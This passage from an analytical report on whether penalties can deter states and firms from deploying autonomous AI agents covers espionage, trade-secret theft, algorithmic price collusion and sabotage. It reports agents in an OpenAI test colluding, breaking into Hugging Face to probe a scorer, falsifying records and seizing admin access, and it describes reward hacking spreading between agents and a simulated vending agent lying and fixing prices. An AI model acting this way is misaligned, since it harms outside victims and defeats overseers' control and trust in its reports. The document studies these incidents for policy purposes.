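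CrowdStrike has more evidence about Vapor Panda, a group it has followed since 2021. It recovered records in which an operator instructed the agents in Chinese and gave times in China Standard Time, and the targets match Beijing's interests. But Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that no government or victim had confirmed the findings. CrowdStrike also sells protection against such attacks, and its account mentions that the operators told their agents to look for machines without its product. Dream and TeamT5 sell security services as well. These firms see intrusions that nobody else does, so their findings shouldn't be dismissed, but all three benefit when customers are alarmed.

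Governments have begun making similar accusations, usually without publishing the evidence. In early December, American officials told *The New York Times* that hackers tied to China had most likely used Artex in recent breaches of systems used by the CIA and the FBI. The officials did not know how significant the breaches were. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the next day the FBI issued a notice, which named no victims, warning of "largely automated cyberattacks" on governments and infrastructure around the world since at least October.

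The best-documented link to a government concerns a scanning system that people built years before anyone thought of giving the job to an agent. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized internet domains that a group of Chinese contractors had used to scan and attack American targets, including NASA and the Senate. Lee (2026) notes in *Dark models* that the contractors worked for a company whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and its army.

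It is thus reasonable to suspect state involvement in most of these agent-run attacks, but the public accounts mention no order from a ministry or an intelligence service. Even if Beijing ordered all of them, they would be weak evidence about whether a state would defy a ban, because most of the conduct looks like political spying, which no agreed rule forbids. The attacks on semiconductor and pharmaceutical organisations may be an exception, because passing trade secrets to Chinese companies would break the commitment that China made in 2015. The attacks do show that somebody thought the gain worth the risk under present conditions.

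### Deniability and fear of falling behind

Deniability lowers p, the chance of a sanction, but does not change G, the gain. If it works, it still makes agents more attractive than human hackers.

There is some evidence that AI makes it harder to trace attacks to the states behind them. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) describes SilkParasite, a group that spied on governments in Central Asia with seven families of malicious software, five of them previously undocumented. Investigators usually recognise a group by the tools it reuses. AI seems to have helped SilkParasite write new tools often enough to weaken that method, and the security firm Bitdefender had only medium confidence that the group was linked to China. Lee adds that Chinese model developers do not report criminal use of their products, so investigators lack information that American developers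 sometimes provide.

Faster attacks are harder to hide, however. Joe Lin, who runs an American company that builds offensive cyber tools, said that attackers using Artex were "trading off on stealth" and on depth. Agents also leave traces, and Vapor Panda's system intermittently exposed its own files to the investigators. A deployer who wants deniability may therefore have to give up some of the scale that makes agents attractive.

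Fear of a rival raises G without making the attack itself more profitable. G is the gain from attacking over the best lawful alternative, and that alternative is worth less if competitors are already cheating. Suppose a firm would earn $110 million by stealing from its rivals, whether or not they steal too. If it stayed honest, it would earn $100 million in a market where everyone else is honest and $70 million in one where its rivals steal from it. Its gain from stealing is $10 million in the first market and $40 million in the second. Believing that its rivals steal is enough to change the firm's decision, even if they are honest. States reason the same way in an arms race. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, observed that China's hackers are often among the first to deploy a better tool, which gives other governments a reason to hurry.

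However, a firm that suspects its rivals of theft could instead spend the money on protecting its own network, which might lawfully recover most of the lost $30 million. Retaliation looks attractive mainly where defence is expensive or doesn't work.

### Military gains beyond computer networks

Armed forces also want autonomy because radio links fail. A remotely piloted drone becomes useless when the enemy jams its signal, and both sides in Ukraine jam heavily. A drone that can guide itself over the last stretch can continue without that signal. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025), a CSIS report, estimates that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent. An increase from 15 to 75 per cent cuts the average number of drones needed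 for each hit from between six and seven to fewer than two. Drones that guide themselves to a target picked by a soldier are less autonomous than the weapons discussed in Geneva, but jamming also gives armies a reason to automate the choice of target.

An agent that acts without waiting for human approval also saves time. A missile travelling at three times the speed of sound covers 30 kilometres in about 29 seconds. If an officer needs 20 seconds to approve a response, nine remain to carry it out. An attacker has a similar incentive when a target is about to move. Speed is worth less when the decision depends on judgement, such as telling a military convoy from refugees. In those cases, a commander may lose more from a quick mistake than from a delay.

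Autonomous weapons can measurably reduce the number of drones an army needs for each hit. To deter armies from using them, a treaty would have to outweigh that advantage.

### What firms could steal

A firm attacking a competitor would mainly want to steal its know-how, raise prices or damage its business. Stealing know-how is the closest of these to what states already do. SOFX's *China-linked hackers driving over 58% of state-sponsored tech attacks* reports CrowdStrike's finding that hackers linked to China carried out more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored intrusions into technology companies in the year to March 2026, with AI assets as their main objective. One group's campaign affected more than 340 American organisations, according to CrowdStrike (2026). A company could benefit from this kind of theft without ordering it, if its government passed on the results.

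The value of stolen know-how depends on how long the thief would otherwise need to develop it. Suppose a new battery design would earn a firm $50 million a year and take two years to develop. Stealing it would start the profits two years earlier, which is worth about $100 million, plus the saved research costs. But if the firm used agents in its own research and they cut the development time to six months, the extra profit from stealing would drop to $25 million. Agents make theft cheaper but also improve the lawful alternative, and it is not obvious which effect is larger.

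AI companies accuse one another of distillation, a form of copying that needs no break-in. A developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but the leading American companies forbid competitors to do it with theirs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax allegedly switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In April 2026 a White House office accused China-based entities of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation.

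Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but if its accusation is right, this is the closest thing on record to large-scale automated taking by one firm from another. It still falls short of the most relevant kind of case, because software can send millions of questions without being an autonomous agent that plans its own steps, and breaking a supplier's terms of use is usually a matter for contract law, though a court might accept other claims. Such conduct would suggest that some firms will use deception at scale when they have a lot to gain and little legal risk.

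Trade secrets more often leave a company with departing employees. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attributes the growing use of trade secret lawsuits partly to fierce competition for engineers. A rich firm that wants a rival's methods can try to hire the people who invented them, which is legal as long as they don't bring the rival's trade secrets with them.

### Higher prices without an agreement

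Pricing algorithms offer a different kind of gain, since the victims are customers and competitors may benefit too. The best-known experiment is by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They put simple learning programs in charge of prices at simulated competing firms. Each program saw recent prices, chose its own and learned from the resulting profit. None could send messages to another, and nobody told them to cooperate. The economists measured the result as:

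Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

Here π is the programs' average profit, πN is the profit under normal competition and πM is the profit the firms would earn if they set prices together as a monopoly. A score of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. With two firms, the programs typically scored between 0.7 and 0.9. If a firm would earn $10 million under competition and $20 million under monopoly pricing, a score of 0.8 means it earns $18 million. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and then both gradually returned to the high price, the same pattern of punishment that keeps human cartels together.

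The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, so sceptics doubted it would happen in real markets. Language models don't have that problem, because their training already covers a great deal about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave GPT-4 agents a similar task and told them to seek long-run profit. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, and seemingly harmless changes to the instructions' wording affected how high prices went.

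The main field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which Assad, Clark, Ershov and colleagues (2024) studied in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* after pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Where two stations competed, margins did not rise when only one adopted the software. When both did, margins rose by 28 per cent, according to the 2020 version of the study. The increase began about a year after adoption, which fits the idea that the algorithms had to learn. Having to infer adoption is a weakness of the study, but better software alone should help a station whether or not its competitor also has it.

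Court cases mostly concern people who used software to coordinate prices and left relatively little to the software itself. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters online, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with competitors and writing code to carry out the agreement. The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 over software that recommended rents to landlords using their competitors' private data, and the company settled in 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 2024 that such software cost American tenants $3.8 billion in 2023. The Federal Trade Commission alleges that an Amazon algorithm called Project Nessie raised prices where it predicted that rivals would follow, and earned the company more than $1 billion. Amazon says the commission has misdescribed the project, which the company abandoned years ago.

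If these estimates are even roughly right, pricing is worth far more to a large firm than most computer break-ins would be, and it may involve no clear offence. Lawmakers would probably write a ban on aggressive agents with hacking in mind, so the ban might not cover pricing.

### Agents told to maximise profit

Simulated businesses show how agents pursue a goal when the deployer leaves the means to them. Andon Labs, which tests agents in business settings, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which an agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year, ordering stock by email, setting prices and handling complaints. In a February 2026 test, Andon Labs told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model finished with an average of $8,017, compared with $5,478 for the previous leader, Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

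Some of the agent's methods were dishonest. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and it lied to suppliers about their competitors' prices. In a version where four agents ran rival machines, it persuaded the other three to fix prices at $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and withheld the names of its own good ones.

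The extra $2,500 does not measure the gain from cheating, because the model may also have been better at buying and selling. It showed signs of realising that it was in a simulation, so it might have treated the lies as moves in a game. More important for deterrence, the simulation had no police, courts or lawsuits, so S, the cost that others impose, was close to zero.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, came closer to measuring this trade-off. They trained small language models to write sales pitches that would win simulated customers from competing sellers. Sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14 per cent, even though the models had been instructed to stay truthful. Here too the customers were language models, and real buyers might learn to avoid a seller who misled them.

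A manager could find such agents convenient, because the order to maximise profit is lawful and the agent lies or fixes prices without being told to. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan, Rilla and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants earned more for reporting higher dice rolls. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12 to 16 per cent were honest when they could give an AI system a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. The stakes were small, and executives have lawyers to warn them. But the experiment is a good illustration of the second of this inquiry's three cases, in which a deployer tolerates wrongdoing it never ordered.

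### Sabotage, and the missing corporate case

Sabotaging a competitor pays only if its customers switch to the saboteur. They may well do so in a market with two telecoms companies, but in a market with 20, most of the benefit goes to competitors who took no risk.

Sabotaging a competitor can be cheap, as a case from Liberia shows. In 2015 an employee of the telecoms company Cellcom hired a British hacker, Daniel Kaye, to damage its rival Lonestar, for up to $10,000 a month. Kaye used a network of hijacked devices to flood Lonestar's systems with traffic. Lonestar lost tens of millions of dollars in revenue, and at one point the attack disrupted internet access across the country. A British court jailed Kaye in 2019. Prosecutors did not suggest that Cellcom knew about the arrangement.

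Large firms have also knowingly broken into rivals' systems. Between 2013 and 2015, Ticketmaster staff manually logged in to a smaller ticket seller's systems with stolen passwords, and the company paid a $10 million criminal fine in 2020. But none of the cases described here shows a large firm knowingly using autonomous agents to break into or sabotage a competitor. Vapor Panda and the Taiwan hackers appear to be spies, the start-up with ten employees sold tools to hacking groups, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any known order from the company.

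That gap is weak evidence that no firm has done it. Anthropic described the first largely agent-run espionage campaign only in November 2025, in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, and the Ticketmaster fine came about five years after the intrusions ended. A company that used agents against a rival in early 2026 might not face charges until the 2030s. Many victims never notice a theft, and those that do may prefer a private settlement to telling customers and shareholders. If each attack had a 5 per cent chance of becoming public within a year, the chance that ten independent attacks would all stay hidden for that year would be 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. For 100 attacks, it would be less than 1 per cent. On these invented odds, the lack of public cases is evidence that the practice isn't common, but it does very little to rule out a few attacks.

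### Why a large firm may gain less than a state

States have many more targets than firms do. A foreign intelligence service may want files from hundreds of ministries, armies and suppliers, so it can spread the cost of an agent system across all of them. A carmaker has perhaps a dozen serious competitors. At the costs used earlier, a system built for $500,000 would not pay for itself against 12 targets, but one bought for $74,000 would.

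States and firms differ even more in their lawful alternatives. A large company that wants a competitor's technology can license it, hire its engineers or buy the whole business. No government can buy an adversary's war plans, so its best lawful alternative to spying is often worth very little, and G is close to the full value of the information.

Stolen information is also harder for a firm to use than for a state. An intelligence service can read a rival's negotiating position without ever revealing it. A manufacturer has to put a stolen design into a product, which the design's owner can buy, take apart and possibly sue over. Market leaders have less to learn from theft, since most of their competitors are behind them. A struggling challenger has more to gain and less to lose if someone traces the theft. It may also be worth less than the fine needed to deter it, which is Coffee's deterrence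 trap.

None of this applies to pricing. If customers have nowhere cheaper to go, a 1 per cent price rise earns an extra $1 billion for a supermarket chain with $100 billion in sales, and $10,000 for a corner shop with $1 million in sales. The firm needs no stolen files or break-in, and it has no better lawful alternative, because open competition keeps its prices down.

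## The danger agents pose to those who deploy them

Against these gains a deployer has to set K, the damage it expects from its own agents. A simple way to estimate it is:

K = q × H × b

- q is the chance that the agents cause serious damage that nobody ordered.
- H is the size of that damage.
- b is the share of it that the deployer bears.

Suppose the firm that plans to raid a competitor sees a 30 per cent chance of $400 million in unplanned damage and would bear half of it. Its expected loss, K, is then $60 million, more than half of the $100 million it hoped to gain.

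Agents might break into the wrong company, possibly one of their deployer's own suppliers. They might disable a network that the deployer uses or shares with its allies. They might also leave the deployer's secrets where outsiders can find them, as Vapor Panda's system did when it exposed its own files to investigators.

States also risk escalation. An agent sent to copy files might disable an air-defence radar by mistake, and the victim might take that for the start of an attack. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, warn that AI-enabled operations could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual stages in between. If the victim correctly blames the deployer and retaliates, the retaliation counts towards S, because others impose it. But a government that cannot trace an attack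 may blame the wrong country or put its forces on alert, and the deployer then faces the resulting crisis even if it is never identified.

Fast attacks may be especially hard to control. In *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer (2021) studied cyber operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine and found that increasing the speed, intensity or control of an operation tends to reduce the other two. *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion*, published by the Modern War Institute, explains that an attacker in a hurry has less time to study the target and refine its methods. If the same is true of agents, a deployer that uses them for their speed will face a higher q. Healey (2022) objected that the theory ignores several key factors. The theory may also hold less well for agents, because they can study a network much faster than people can, so a quick attack need not be badly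 prepared.

### NotPetya

The best-known state attack to escape its target is NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from computer to computer by itself. It struck Ukrainian ministries, banks and companies in June 2017 and then spread around the world. The White House blamed the Russian military, put the damage at billions of dollars and called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate". The shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The article also cites an estimate by the security firm ESET that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine. Security firms can count infected machines more easily than lost money, so Ukraine's share of the financial cost may have been lower.

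NotPetya also infected computers in Russia, and Russia cited those infections when it denied responsibility (Fortune, 2018). A little self-inflicted damage may therefore help an attacker avoid blame. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative, nobody has tried to measure the harm inside Russia.

If Russia's planners considered K at all, it was too small to stop them. Much of the unplanned damage fell on foreign companies, which made b low. The Irregular Warfare Initiative notes that fear of such spillover makes states somewhat cautious, although the unintended effects of cyber operations have usually been limited. NotPetya may therefore be unusual.

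Unlike a simple self-spreading program such as NotPetya, an agent might recognise that it had entered the wrong network and leave. But it might also find ways into places that its deployer had never considered.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed example so far involves OpenAI's agents. In July 2026 the company was testing how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Each agent was supposed to attack a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, working alone and without internet access. OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it uses in its public products because it wanted to see what the models could do without them. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release.

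The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of these were unintentionally impossible. Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents divided the work among themselves, and one sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

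The agents were apparently trying to cheat on the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but their messages show that they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack did not improve their scores.

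Many agents recorded in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task. One paused for that reason, then continued after another agent wrote "GO" on the message board. Some refused to take part, but more than 90 per cent of 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined in. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they falsified parts of at least 96 records while trying to fool the scorer. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the investigators relied on AI tools to read most of the material, so they may have missed some events.

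Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. They also gained access to five customer datasets, according to Hugging Face's statement in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI was also a victim. Agents had already caused an outage in one of its internal services on 4 July. OpenAI says in its technical report that they later took administrator control of a research cluster, gained access to keys for other systems and may have exposed part of the company's internal infrastructure to the internet. An internal key also ended up on an outside site. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, rebuilt the cluster and stopped all use of the research model. OpenAI says that the agents did not affect customer data or its products.

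An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents. The next day, after contacting Hugging Face, OpenAI linked them to the break-in there. By then Hugging Face had announced the break-in and reported it to the police (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

The investigation used 3 million hours of computing on specialised chips. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that experts valued this at between $4 million and $15 million, though OpenAI may have taken the chips from its existing research budget. The delay probably cost more. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that new safeguards add about 20 per cent to the computing needed for some training. Applied to $1 billion of computing a year, they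 would cost $200 million.

Only part of this is K. OpenAI said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack on Hugging Face, and that a separate model, Astra, had reached a risk level at which its own policy required a pause. Other costs, such as California's lawsuit, belong in S. Hugging Face's chief executive also asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. But even if nobody had traced the attack, OpenAI would have had to rebuild its cluster, and it would probably still have given up the model.

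A deployer that ordered an attack would probably watch its agents more closely than OpenAI did. But it would have to remove safeguards that stop a model from breaking into other people's systems, since those would stop the attack. OpenAI's incident was also one of many. Anthropic found three cases of its own when it looked, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more across the major AI companies.

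### Cheating that spreads between agents

The "GO" message suggests that agents can lead one another into misconduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete, but 7 per cent of agents working alone still cheated.

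Vaid then gave teams a shared record that marked a teammate's code as accepted if it passed the test. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Part of that gap might arise because a problem that led one agent to cheat might lead the next to do the same. But when Vaid planted the cheats, a single accepted one still raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent in the same model, and from 9 to 86 per cent in the older GPT-4.1.

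Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. In networks of 256 agents where Vaid had planted one cheater, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall cheating rate to 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without warnings.

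The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case outside these experiments, in which fraudulent mathematical proofs spread through a shared library because the system automatically added every proof its checker accepted.

A firm that sends agents to raid a competitor has to treat some rule-breaking as acceptable, and every successful break-in adds another example to the agents' shared record. The agents might start to break the firm's own rules too, for instance by inventing "stolen" files to meet a target or by hiding a failed attempt that could lead investigators back to the firm. Training might make this worse. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues, 2025) found that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to sabotage safety research and cooperate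 with hackers.

However, MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced this wider misconduct by telling the model that the cheating was allowed. An agent that attacks a competitor on clear orders is obeying its deployer, so it might remain obedient in other respects. If so, a firm that explicitly orders its agents to break the law could face less danger from them than a firm whose agents learn to do so without its knowledge.

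Vaid's experiments do not settle the question, because they involved only programming tasks and no agent had orders to harm an outsider. They also suggest that a deployer could limit the problem by choosing its model carefully and starting each job with new agents. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent.

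### Where self-interest fails

If K were always large, deployers would restrain themselves and a ban would add little. OpenAI paused training three months before California sued it, so a company can respond to this danger without a court order. But self-interest is much less reliable when others suffer most of the damage. If the raiding firm bore a tenth of the $400 million in unplanned damage instead of half, K would fall from $60 million to $12 million, even though the total harm would be the same. A law that makes deployers pay for the damage to others can correct this only as far as victims can trace the damage and win their cases.

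Leaders may also underestimate the risk. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. In late May, one team noticed agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the test, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. The leaders who dealt with July's outage did not understand the significance of the messages. If a company that builds these models can miss such signs, a retailer or ministry that only uses them could easily miss them too.

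Tests of single agents can add to this false confidence. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents that are safe individually may not be safe in a group, and that copies of the same model may go wrong together. Suppose each of 700 agents has a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target. If they act independently, about seven will. If they all respond identically, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 700 will. The average is seven in both cases, but the second is far more dangerous, and a manager may not see it happen in a few dozen trials.

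Some deployers will understand the danger and accept it because losing to a rival looks worse. A government that expects to lose a war may tolerate a serious risk to its own networks. Competing companies face a milder version of this pressure, since a company has less reason to slow down alone if its competitors will overtake it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that laboratories and countries need tools to coordinate the pace of development.

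Better control over agents creates a different problem, because it lowers K and so makes a deliberate attack more attractive. Suppose the raiding firm faces a $600 million penalty with a one-in-ten chance that anyone imposes it. Improved monitoring then cuts the chance of serious unplanned damage from 30 to 5 per cent:

| | Weak control | Better control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of unplanned damage (q) | 30% | 5% |
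| Expected damage to the firm (K) | $60m | $10m |
| Net gain from the raid (G − K) | $40m | $90m |
| Expected penalty (p × S) | $60m | $60m |
| Does the raid pay? | No | Yes |

The law has not changed, but it no longer deters the firm. To do so again, the penalty would have to exceed $900 million.

How far this applies depends on the kind of control. After the attack, OpenAI found that the standard instructions and software around ChatGPT could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. Such safeguards would be of little use to a deliberate attacker, who wants agents that will break into the chosen target and nothing else. Tools that keep agents on task or stop them quickly would help the attacker far more, unless the agents also refused illegal orders.

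None of this justifies leaving agents poorly controlled. OpenAI says its newer monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Better control prevents accidents and makes agents safer for lawful work. But as control improves, deployers will have less to fear from their own agents, and deterrence will depend more on penalties.

### Agents beyond anyone's control

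In July OpenAI could still stop its agents by ending the tests, because the agents depended on its computers. An agent that could copy itself elsewhere and get its own computing power might keep running after its deployer wanted it to stop. Threatening the deployer would then be useless, because the deployer could not call the agent off. Generous and colleagues argue that sanctions, legal liability and even force might not deter the agent either, because deterrence only works on an adversary that weighs threats and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. In 2025 they thought such an agent might be unlikely in the near term.

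The threat of punishment can therefore prevent this kind of disaster only while the deployer still has control. After that, the threat might do harm if a firm that fears ruin hides the escape from people who could help contain it. Lawmakers could reduce the temptation to hide an escape by setting a much lower penalty for deployers that report a loss of control immediately.

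## Detecting the attack, identifying the deployer and proving knowledge

A heavier penalty does little to deter attacks if nobody can show who is responsible. Before a court can fine a firm for an attack, the victim has to notice it, and investigators have to trace it to the people who ran the agents and connect those people to the firm. For most serious crimes, the prosecutor must also show what the firm's managers knew or intended.

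Proving knowledge matters less when the deployer is a state. A government answers for its intelligence agencies even when they exceed their orders, so accusers usually only have to show that an agency carried out the attack. They also don't have to prove this beyond reasonable doubt, as a prosecutor would, because a government can impose sanctions without going to court once it has convinced itself and its allies.

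### Noticing the attack

Victims soon notice sabotage, because something stops working. Data theft is easier to miss, since the owner still has the files. The security firm Mandiant reported in *M-Trends 2025* that 57 per cent of the organisations whose break-ins it investigated in 2024 first heard about them from an outsider, and that figure leaves out break-ins that nobody discovered.

AI agents can both raise and lower the chance that an attack is detected. In November 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a system that found flaws in popular web software and attacked through them with no human involved at any stage. Two months earlier, Google had seen no fully autonomous attacks, according to Riley (2026) in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. The attackers seem to have been most interested in French media, entertainment and education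 websites. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave obvious traces even when they succeed. Riley makes a similar point about the open-source attack frameworks that other groups use, but says it holds only for now.

The failed attempts an AI agent makes during an attack are more useful for punishing the attack than for stopping it. A fast agent may finish before anyone reacts, but thousands of its failed attempts remain in the victim's logs, where investigators can find them months later unless someone has deleted the logs.

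However, a security team busy with many clumsy attacks may overlook a serious one. Otto reports that after software makers fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, most of them useless and probably written by AI. Defenders can have their own agents read logs, as METR's investigators did with the messages between OpenAI's agents, though a small company may have neither the tools nor the logs.

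### From the traces to an operator

Investigators usually identify attackers by their tools, servers, targets, language and working hours. Skill used to be another clue, because few groups outside governments could run a large campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that this clue no longer works. A lone activist, scattered criminals and a state espionage operator each sustained campaigns against many victims, which would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic had already questioned the link between skill and danger after studying 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

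An obvious attack can therefore still be hard to trace. Google based its attribution of the fully automated system on Russian-language comments in the code and named no group or state. The language of a comment is weak evidence of who employs its author.

An attack can become easier to detect but harder to deter if it also becomes harder to trace. In the opening example, the chances of detection, tracing and sanction were 50, 50 and 40 per cent. Suppose noisy agents raise the chance of detection to 80 per cent, but the spread of shared tools cuts the chance of tracing to 30 per cent. Then p = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.096, slightly less than the original 0.1, and the penalty needed to deter the raid rises from $900 million to about $938 million.

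The company that supplies the model can often learn much more about an attack than the victim can, because it can see what the operator asked the model to do. When Anthropic investigated an espionage operation against about 50 organisations, it found details that a victim could hardly have learned from its own logs. It traced the operation to Chinese speakers who probably lived in the city of Changsha, and identified two of them as undergraduates. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was being interviewed by another for a job in offensive hacking.

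Even an AI supplier can't always tell who is using its model. One account in Anthropic's report belonged to a reseller and carried requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. Other attackers ran their agents on access stolen from legitimate companies, so the activity appeared to come from those companies. One activist ran a campaign this way for a month. Investigators could therefore blame an innocent firm, and a guilty firm could claim that someone had stolen its access.

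Records also expire. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that Anthropic requires queries to its Fable model to be retained for 30 days to detect misuse. If a supplier kept ordinary queries for only that long, a victim who discovered a theft after six weeks would be too late to obtain them, unless the supplier had already flagged the account.

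### Models whose makers report nothing

Lee, of the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that attacks with Chinese models are harder to trace and stop because the developers do not disclose criminal use. Anthropic, by contrast, publicly attributed the 2025 espionage campaign on its service to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Without such reports, investigators have only the traces the attacker leaves. After the Taiwan attack, Dream could not determine which model the agents had used.

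A duty to report misuse would solve only part of this problem. If an operator uses DeepSeek's online service, DeepSeek may hold records of the attack, and the Chinese authorities could demand them even if foreign investigators could not. But if the operator downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the developer has no records of the attack to report.

Investigators sometimes succeed without a supplier's help. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, linked an autonomous campaign that used DeepSeek to a Chinese-speaking attacker with two known aliases. CrowdStrike recovered Vapor Panda's instructions to its agents, and Google found the fully automated system on an exposed server that also held data from its victims. But an alias doesn't identify the attacker's employer, and finding exposed files takes luck. Attackers who avoid such mistakes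 are less likely to appear in published cases.

Records may also be held by a company the user did not knowingly use. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude. The forwarded requests included surveillance footage of a tracked person, from a user probably affiliated with China's army. A user who chose a Chinese model to avoid American records could therefore still have appeared in them.

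Lee is probably right that unreported models lower the odds of tracing an attack, but nobody has measured by how much.

### From the operator to a firm or government

Investigators who identify the person instructing the agents still have to show whom that person worked for. The best evidence is usually a contract, a salary, a payment or proof of who received the stolen files. The students in Changsha collected material that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence, but that doesn't prove anyone in Beijing asked for it. Anthropic also found that the students concentrated their hands-on break-ins on Chinese victims, which would be unusual for people working for China's government.

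Investigators can sometimes link an attack to its deployer more firmly by comparing it with a group's past attacks. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking operator whose group had targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine or European defence. The group's methods and targets matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments have identified as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. Such comparisons work only while a group keeps some of its old habits, and agents make those habits easier to change.

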